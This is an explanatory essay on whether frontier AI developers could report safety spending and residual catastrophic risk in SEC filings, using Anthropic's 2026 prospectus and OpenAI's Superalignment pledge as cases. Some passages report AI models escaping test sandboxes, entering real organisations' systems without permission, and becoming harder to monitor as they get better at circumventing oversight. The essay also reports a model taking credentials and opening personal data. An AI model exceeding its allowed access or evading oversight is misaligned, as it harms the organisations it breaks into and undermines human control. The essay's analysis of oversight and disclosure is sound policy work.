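# Could AI developers report safety spending and residual risk in their financial disclosures?

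## What financial reports contain and what safety reporting would add

Financial disclosure is the system under which companies that raise money from the public publish their accounts and describe their risks. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, writes the detailed rules and puts the reports on EDGAR, its free public database. Congress passed the founding laws in 1933 and 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash, mainly to help investors decide whether to buy or sell shares and how to vote them.

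Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to enter that system. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and must now file regular reports. SEC forms have no line for two things outsiders might want to know about such a company. The first is its safety investment, meaning the money, staff and computing power it uses to prevent its models from causing serious harm. The second is its residual risk, meaning the chance of mass-scale harm (such as an AI-aided biological attack or loss of control over AI systems) that remains after its precautions.

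### Who files, and what

A company must report regularly to the SEC if it sells shares to the public, lists on a US exchange, or has too many shareholders. According to Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, the shareholder rule originally covered companies with 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets. Since the JOBS Act of 2012, it has covered companies with $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, not wealthy). Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) add in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that staff who receive shares as pay do not count, and that a pooled investment vehicle counts as a single holder however many people put money into it. A developer can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars without having to publish regular reports, though it is still subject to the laws against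 fraud. Safety reporting that relied on SEC filings would reach only the developers that go public, and it would give the others another reason to stay private.

A company files a prospectus (Form S-1) before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus describes the business, its risks, how the company plans to use the money, the managers and their pay, and the largest shareholders, and it includes audited accounts. Investors who bought in the offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

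The annual report (Form 10-K) has a fixed order of items. Item 1 describes the business, Item 1A lists the risk factors, Item 7 gives management's discussion of the results, and Item 8 contains the audited accounts. Item 4, unusually, covers mine safety violations.

Companies file a current report (Form 8-K) to disclose a single event, usually within four business days. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require a report, while others, such as a cyberattack, require one only if the company judges them important enough to investors.

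Companies also file a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) after each of the first three quarters. These reports are unaudited and less comprehensive than the annual report (Grauer, *How to Read a 10-K*, 2020). They may become rarer, because the SEC (2026) proposed on 5 May to let companies file half-yearly reports instead, on a new Form 10-S (SEC, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites a tracker by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, showing that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of 8 August. It was still a proposal on 24 November, when four Wharton professors argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

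The change would not affect an annual safety figure, but it would affect one meant to track a developer between annual reports, since a company might release several models in six months. A separate SEC proposal may matter more for newcomers like Anthropic. It would let large newly public companies avoid many of the strongest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026).

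### Audited accounts and unaudited narrative

An annual report contains two kinds of material, which are checked very differently. An independent accountant audits the financial statements and, at large companies, also reports on the internal controls that produce them. Management writes the risk factors and the discussion of results. The auditor reads these sections for conflicts with the financial statements but gives no opinion on whether they are right. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains that the chief executive and the finance chief must certify the whole document, and that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements anywhere in it. The SEC does not vouch for a report's accuracy, though its staff must review each company's financial statements at least once every three years.

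Today a developer's remarks about catastrophic risk would fall in the narrative, most likely under risk factors. According to the SEC's guide, companies in practice use this section to describe risks and leave out how they address them, so readers cannot work out the residual risk. The section also tends to contain boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any company's filing. Strauss and colleagues report that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2024 annual reports, and they cite an academic study that found the AI passages of Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce superficial.

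A 1995 law protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings. Securities Law Blog advises that the warnings should name specific, important risks and leave out those that apply to any company. The protection also holds if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, it covers companies that already report to the SEC and outside reviewers who speak on their behalf, which could matter if a developer hired someone to assess its safety work.

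This protection has exceptions, though, and two of them bear on AI developers. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* notes that it does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering or anything inside the audited financial statements. The usual explanation for the first exception is that a company selling shares for the first time has no public track record for buyers to judge its forecasts against, and a strong incentive to make those forecasts optimistic. Such a company has to rely instead on "bespeaks caution", a doctrine developed by judges under which a forecast with adequate warnings does not count as misleading.

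If a developer says in its prospectus that it plans to use a fifth of next year's computing power for safety, the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover that statement. A year later, the same statement would be protected in management's discussion but not in the notes to the accounts, which an auditor checks. A cautious lawyer will presumably want as few safety forecasts as possible in a prospectus, and none in the accounts.

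### Why safety spending is invisible

US accounting rules require a company to treat most research and development as an expense in the year it spends the money and to disclose the total, but not to say what the research was for. A developer can therefore report a single figure that combines the salaries of people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who make models more capable with the cost of the computing power both groups use.

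Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $800 million on safety. The next year, it moves half of the safety money to training bigger models. Its financial reports would show $10 billion in research spending for both years, and an auditor would be right to approve both figures.

Some safety costs are not recorded as research. The filters that screen users' requests run every time someone uses the product, so a company may record their cost as a cost of revenue. It may record the cost of lawyers and policy staff as administration. An accounting rule that applies to financial years starting after 15 December 2026 will make companies break these expenses down by type, such as pay and depreciation, but not by purpose. Even a company willing to report its safety spending would have to decide what to count, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably,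 makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

### What the law counts as material

Investors might argue that developers already have to disclose safety spending and residual risk because this information is important. The argument would depend on materiality, the US test for which facts are important enough that a company may not misstate them, or omit them where the omission misleads.

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five of its own people on TSC's board, which then proposed to sell TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out important facts. An appeals court defined material facts as all those a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court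 found that too loose and held that a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court worried that a lower bar would lead frightened managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which might well describe a hundred pages of safety test results.

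Catastrophic risk concerns events that may never happen, whereas a merger document deals mostly with past events, so the relevant case is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to a buyer. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". Under this test, even an unlikely event can be material if its effects would be very large.

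This test looks promising for AI risk, which people already think about in terms of probability and magnitude, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Court set no threshold. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* raises the question of whether probability times magnitude must reach $1 million, $10 million or some other sum, and adds that juries may misjudge how likely an event once looked when they already know it happened. The second, deeper weakness is that magnitude in *Basic* means the size of the event for the company whose shares people are trading, so harm to third parties counts only through what it costs that company.

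(Materiality also does not create a duty to speak. In *Basic* the Court kept the two questions apart. Roughly, a company may keep quiet about a material fact unless some rule requires it to report the fact or its silence makes another statement misleading.)

### How much of the harm investors would bear

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Shareholders have limited liability, so the most they can lose is the value of their shares. Their expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. The expected harm is 1% of $50 trillion, or $500 billion. A report that covers only the risk to investors would therefore account for about 3% of the expected harm.

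The share of the expected loss that shareholders bear does not depend on how likely the disaster is. If *V* is the company's value, *H* the harm and *p* the chance of it, shareholders expect to lose *p* × *V* and the world expects to lose *p* × *H*, so shareholders bear *V*/*H* of the loss whenever the harm exceeds the company's value. Making the disaster less likely reduces both losses in the same proportion. Making it smaller does not help shareholders until the harm falls below the company's value of $1.5 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, a precaution that cut the damage from $50 trillion to $5 trillion would reduce the world's expected loss by $450 billion, but it would be worth nothing to shareholders, for whom the company writes its reports.

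The same gap affects spending decisions. Halving the 1% chance is worth $7.5 billion to shareholders and $250 billion to the world. If the reduction costs $20 billion, a manager who works only for shareholders should turn it down, and could disclose that decision without embarrassment.

Two considerations partly offset this. First, a 1% chance of losing everything is arguably material on its own, so a company would probably disclose it as a risk factor, which anyone could read. But the same sentence could describe a harm of $2 trillion or $50 trillion. Second, many large shareholders own a slice of the whole stock market, and a $50 trillion disaster would hit their other holdings too. They therefore have a financial reason to want fuller disclosure, though the test in *Basic* does not obviously count that reason.

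Moini wants large private developers to publish the same reports as listed ones, but calls securities law the wrong tool for regulating AI safety. Moini is right about harm beyond the company's own value, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. Strauss and colleagues are more hopeful, and would base AI oversight on material effects on a company's operations, customers or financial results instead of technical thresholds. That should work well for outages, lawsuits and faulty products, where the company bears most of the damage, and least well for catastrophes.

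European Union rules on sustainability reporting use a wider test, double materiality. A company reports a matter if it significantly affects the company's finances or if it involves a significant effect by the company on people or the environment. For a potential harm, the company considers severity and likelihood, as in *Basic*, but counts the victims' losses instead of the shareholders'. In the example, the full $500 billion would count. The wider test has no obvious enforcer. An investor who loses money on a false statement has a reason to sue and a sum to claim, but a member of the public whom a developer has exposed to a slightly higher risk has neither.

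### Four kinds of measure

"Safety reporting" can mean four things, which differ in how easily someone could check them and how much they reveal about danger.

Input measures count the money, staff and computing power a company devotes to safety. They fit financial reports best, because companies already track costs and auditors check them. But they are the least informative about danger, since a company can spend a lot on safety ineffectively, or spend more because its models have become more dangerous.

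Activity measures count work done, such as the number of tests run before a release. An outsider can verify the count, but a developer chooses its own tests, and a thousand easy ones may be worth less than ten hard ones.

Outcome measures, which count what went wrong, work well where accidents are common, as in mining, but are nearly useless for catastrophes. A developer with a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster has about a 95% chance of a clean record over five years, and one with a 0.1% chance has about a 99.5% chance, so their records will almost certainly look identical. Counts of smaller incidents and near misses are more informative, provided that companies define them in the same way and do not benefit from failing to notice them.

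Residual risk is what the public cares about, and it is the hardest to put in a filing. There is no agreed method for estimating it, so auditors would have no standard to check it against. The legal protection for forecasts may not cover it either. The 1995 law protects financial projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them, and a probability of catastrophe does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The law lets the SEC add other kinds of estimate by rule. Unless the SEC did so, a developer that published an honest estimate of 1% would take a legal risk that a developer publishing only boilerplate would avoid.

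## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and what other developers tell investors

In the prospectus it filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026, Anthropic bluntly warned investors that AI could be a catastrophe for humanity. It also went beyond boilerplate by detailing its own failures. It did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the filing probably contains no safety budget either.

### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

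The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the 240,000-word filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares that with 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta, and calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Reading the risk factors alone would take more than four and a half hours at 250 words a minute, and a warning is easy to miss in a text that long.

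ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and by outside researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Taken literally, the sentence describes what some people fear would happen without those safeguards, so it does not address residual risk.

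Other passages come closer to disclosing residual risk. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also tells investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Together, these passages imply that some risk remains, but not how much.

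Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That estimate is about AI in general, not Anthropic's own models, which is a fair reason to keep it out of a prospectus. Another reason is legal risk. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, investors can sue over an opinion in a prospectus if the company did not sincerely hold it, or if the company misled them by leaving out facts about its basis. A developer that published such an estimate would therefore need to be ready to explain how it reached the figure.

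In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in September, Semafor asked how Anthropic's lawyers would write a risk factor about ending civilisation. They wrote it in the passive voice, which is one of the main complaints in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) by Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely. He also finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling its models as routine, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". That criticism is fair if the comparison is with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, but the warning is extraordinary compared with any other company's prospectus.

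Anthropic is more direct about oversight, probably because that part describes its own systems. It warns that its models are becoming harder to monitor as they get better at circumventing oversight, and that they may work faster than human reviewers can follow. The models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do an increasing amount of its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models can also conceal their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

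That last admission matters for any future reporting rule because an estimate of residual risk would depend partly on those measurements. If Anthropic published an estimate every year using the same method, the figure could stay flat while the evidence behind it got weaker, and a reader who saw only the figure would not know.

Anthropic comes closest to stating how much damage AI could do when it warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It thus concedes in a legal document that everyone else could lose more than its shareholders can. Anthropic does not develop the point, and the US materiality test does not require it to. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, observes that the prospectus presents each harm as a possible cost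 to Anthropic, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" for the costs to everyone else.

### A warning that changed within a week

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, mainly to add its third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the risk factors had also changed. The new text concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules on which precautions it must take as its models become more capable. Anthropic told investors that, on its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its models may soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

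This is arguably the most useful safety sentence in the filing, because it is specific to one company, refers to a published threshold, and makes a prediction that readers can check later. It is also a forecast in a prospectus, which the 1995 law does not protect, so a cautious lawyer would have had good reason to leave it out. But leaving it out was legally risky too, because investors can sue over a prospectus that omits a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading them. If that is why the company included the sentence, the threat of liability led to a safety disclosure that no form requires.

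This pressure lasts only through the offering, because a company has to keep its prospectus accurate while it is selling the shares. After that, it generally updates its risk factors only in its periodic reports.

### The models that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside contractor's systems and entered a real organisation's computers without permission. By September the number of known cases had risen to four, all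 in tests built by the same contractor. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find them, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

Anthropic also told investors about the four cases. Mills reports that in one of them, the model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

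Leaving the incidents out would have been hard because of a 2021 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, including California. In a lawsuit against Alphabet over a privacy flaw in its Google+ network, the court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Under that ruling, a developer cannot safely write that its models "might" break into someone's systems if it knows they already have. The ruling probably explains wording such as "have been and may".

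*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays several criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that Anthropic, in an earlier letter to Congress, blamed the incidents on misconfiguration and denied that they showed misaligned goals, then later walked this back. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The statement to investors makes a narrower claim, that the company looked for evidence of misaligned goals and found none. Perhaps the company had learned from its first attempt, but a false statement in a prospectus also has more serious consequences.

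Anthropic found these four cases because it searched for them. A developer that never searched its transcripts could truthfully tell investors that it knew of no such incidents, and its filing would look better. Investors can't use a count as an outcome measure without knowing how thoroughly the company searched, so the four should be reported alongside the 481 million.

### The safety budget that probably isn't there

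The filing probably contains no figure for safety spending, safety staff or the computing power used for safety, though the evidence for this is indirect. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from a close reading include the money Anthropic has raised ($141 billion), the cash it holds ($131 billion) and its cash flow. The only one about safety is the judgement that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs". Critics were attacking Anthropic's safety record that month, so a safety budget would have been news. US accounting rules do not require companies to disclose one.

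Anthropic lost $567 million on operations in the third quarter, on revenue of just under $17 billion. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented on short-term contracts, which costs more than power reserved years ahead, and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic reports the short-term contracts separately because contract length affects profits and so matters to investors. The donation programme shows that a company can isolate a cost with a public purpose when the money moves in a distinct transaction. Safety research has no such transaction, because the same employees and chips may do both safety work and other work on the same day.

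Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, the first 5% is worth about $50 billion. The fund is meant for things like large donations, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic says it keeps safety research, biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits in the company because they have for-profit value as well as public benefit.

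The large number that investors can see is therefore not a measure of safety spending. A published safety figure could also be misleading. If Anthropic published a total for "mission" spending based on that list, it would combine discounts on its own product with research on controlling its models, so a sales promotion could raise the total.

Even a perfect figure for safety spending would also leave out revenue that a developer gives up for safety. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic had made many safety choices in the past year that cost it commercially, including supporting a California AI safety law, filtering biological questions very aggressively, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive. Most of the cost, however, is revenue the company never earned, and delaying a model for two months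 is not recorded as an expense. Judged by safety spending, a developer that employed a large safety team and released every model immediately would look more careful than one with a smaller team that sometimes delayed releases.

### The Public Benefit Report and the Delaware duty behind it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that writes a public purpose into its charter. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. This is similar to double materiality, since harm to outsiders counts in its own right.

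Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, attaches a reporting duty to that status. At least once every two years the company must send its stockholders a statement with four elements:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information on how the company has done against those standards
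- the board's assessment of whether it succeeded.

The board sets the standards and judges the company's performance against them. Delaware does not require an outside standard or outside verification, although a company can commit itself to either in its charter or bylaws. The duty is not owed to the public, and the company does not have to give them the statement.

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, those who sue must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If Anthropic were valued at $1 trillion, $2 million would be 0.0002% of the company, so almost any pension fund could qualify. Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. A decision to spend either a little or a lot on safety will nearly always meet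 that test.

Anthropic goes beyond Delaware's requirements by making its report public and promising a new one each year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five "pillars", which are goals worded as if the company had already reached them. The first, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", takes up three pages. Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects most of its directors, add a closing commentary.

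In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof of our progress" and gives counts of good things Claude has done, such as helping defenders find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures under the Delaware duty describe effort rather than results. On safety, the foreword and the web page that introduces the report don't quantify the effort either, as they give no figure for spending, staff or computing power.

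In Anthropic's defence, there is no agreed way to measure results in preventing catastrophe, and a developer that invented one would be open to the accusation of marking its own work. Outside the prospectus, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the remaining danger in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". But the lack of an agreed measure of results does not prevent a developer from reporting inputs. Nothing in Delaware law prevents a board that is free to choose its own standards from choosing the share of computing power that goes to safety research, defining it in a paragraph and reporting it every year.

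### Warnings that commit the company to nothing

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds more powerful AI) while warning that it could escape human control.

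Anthropic's filing supports the factual half of that charge. On Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow down alone, and that it regards further restraint as worthwhile only if the whole industry joins in. Anthropic also warns that the capabilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

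These risk factors give investors a very clear account of the conflict between speed and precaution, but they don't oblige Anthropic to do anything about it. Risk factors protect a company by showing that it warned people, and once it has warned them it can carry on. A developer can therefore weaken its precautions and stay honest with investors, as long as it updates its risk factors. Calvin's list contains an example: the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

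Amodei defends the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and the strategy behind them as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for everyone. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks. No disclosure rule could settle whether that strategy is sound, which is a question about AI policy, but a rule could show whether the company spends what the strategy implies.

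Shareholders who dislike what they read have few ways to act on it. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and the trust chooses the majority of the board, so outside investors can't vote the managers out. They can sell, and if enough of them sold over safety, the share price would fall. That would matter to Anthropic because it has promised about $895 billion for computing power and infrastructure and may need to raise more. Disclosure in Anthropic's case therefore has to work through the share price, through customers and regulators who read the filings, or through lawsuits. Anthropic warns in its risk factors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives it a reason to make fewer of them.

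### The listing and the first annual report

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. The company itself was selling all but about 24 million of them. Trading opened on Nasdaq on 19 November, while more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

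Anthropic's first annual report is due by 31 March 2027. Its financial year ends on 31 December, and it identified itself as a "non-accelerated filer", which gives it 90 days to report. Companies in this category are usually small, but a newly public company of any size starts there because it has not yet been reporting for a year. Anthropic will not file a quarterly report before the annual one, because the prospectus already covers the third quarter.

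Management and the auditor of a newly listed company also don't have to report on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work until its second annual report. If Anthropic chose to include a safety figure in its first annual report, readers would have less assurance about it than they would a year later.

The second annual report may be the more interesting document, because readers can then compare two full years of risk factors line by line. If Anthropic wrote in 2027 that its ability to measure its models "may decline" and in 2028 that it "has declined", investors would learn more from the change of tense than from the length of the section.

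### Other developers and the wider market

Most listed developers are parts of much larger companies, which disclose less to investors. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet disclosed $49.3 billion of research and development, Meta $43.9 billion and Microsoft $29.5 billion (for the year to June). Each company gave a single total that combined AI with other work, from phones to data centres, and gave no figure for AI safety. The AI passages in their risk factors covered ordinary business harms, such as inaccurate or biased output, lawsuits and new regulation. Microsoft warned in a heading of "reputational or competitive harm or liability".

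These companies do discuss catastrophe with other audiences. In February 2025 Meta published a safety framework that names catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, and describes when it would stop developing a model. The materiality test may explain why they tell investors less about such risks than Anthropic does. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so its lawyers can reasonably treat AI disasters as unlikely to affect the share price, whereas Anthropic sells little besides AI models. An AI specialist therefore has to disclose more than a conglomerate that trains equally dangerous models.

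Meta has also voluntarily disclosed a figure for safety spending. Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that the company had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, about $5 billion of it in the previous year. Most of the money went to policing what people post on its platforms. Zuckerberg did not define the figure in a way that would let an outsider recalculate it or compare it with another company's. His testimony at least shows that a listed company can produce a safety figure when a legislature asks.

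SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go to such extremes, SpaceX's prospectus, four months before Anthropic's, contained no comparable warning. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, broke research spending down by type of cost in their prospectuses, including the cloud computing they bought. This is a little closer to a safety figure than a single total, but a test for dangerous abilities and a training run for a bigger model would still fall under the same heading.

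*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of how US companies describe AI risk, covers many companies besides AI developers. It examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed over five years. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

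The number of companies mentioning AI rose tenfold in four years, and much of their text is interchangeable. This suggests that companies quickly learned they ought to say something and copied one another's wording. The lack of detail on precautions matters more here, because readers need that detail to judge residual risk.

OpenAI will probably be the next large developer to file. It had submitted its paperwork by June, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027. Its operating company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it has the same duty to report to stockholders. A company can keep its draft prospectus confidential while SEC staff review it but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI's lawyers will be able to consult Anthropic's risk factors when they write their own.

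## OpenAI's pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to safety

In 2023, long before it prepared to list its shares, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety. Within a year, people who knew the project told a reporter that the company had not kept its pledge. Much of the dispute was about what the figure meant, which a reporting rule would also have to define.

### The wording of the promise

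On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), would lead the team, which had four years to solve the core technical problems.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. Right after announcing the team, OpenAI commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. It later spreads the same 20% over four years and assigns it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In that second passage, OpenAI calls the team its chief bet on basic research and says it expects many other teams to contribute.

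The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company had 1,000 units four years later, dedicating 20 units would keep the promise, even though those units would fall from a fifth of OpenAI's total to 2%. Many people missed this limit. A South China Morning Post headline said the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, without mentioning a date.

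OpenAI also left the timing unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models safer and to limit misuse, bias and similar harms. A reader could reasonably conclude that those efforts did not count towards the 20%.

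### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got the promised allocation. They said it got a far smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

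The sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Leike backed the central claim under his own name, writing after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

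A more precise figure comes third-hand, from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an article about a New Yorker investigation. It puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. If that is right, the share is a tenth or less of what most people thought OpenAI had promised, though the promise would have allowed it if read as letting OpenAI leave most of the computing power until the end.

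Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which meant focusing more on models under development and less on theories about future ones.

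Spreading the staff across other teams may be a defensible way to organise research, but it made the promise much harder to check, because it left no department whose budget an accountant could match to the 20%. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left.

### How OpenAI answered the Senate

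On 22 July 2024 five US senators sent Altman a letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20% "of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was. They also left out the pledge's words "secured to date".

OpenAI replied nine days later. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that the company said it would keep its promise, which it described as 20% of its computing power for safety-related research over multiple years. It told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team's. Altman repeated the point on social media the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces his post, which promises at least 20% for safety "across the entire company".

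OpenAI's account of its 2023 promise was only partly right. The second version of the promise does assign the compute to a problem rather than a team, but that problem was superintelligence, and OpenAI had presented its other safety work as additional. By August 2024 the percentage was the same, but the list of work that counted towards it was much longer and included work the company was already doing. OpenAI did not say how much of the promised compute it had used so far.

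The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so on the loosest reading nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken it. If the company goes public that year, as some expect, its lawyers will have to decide whether to mention the pledge in the prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in that document.

### What developers have said about safety budgets since

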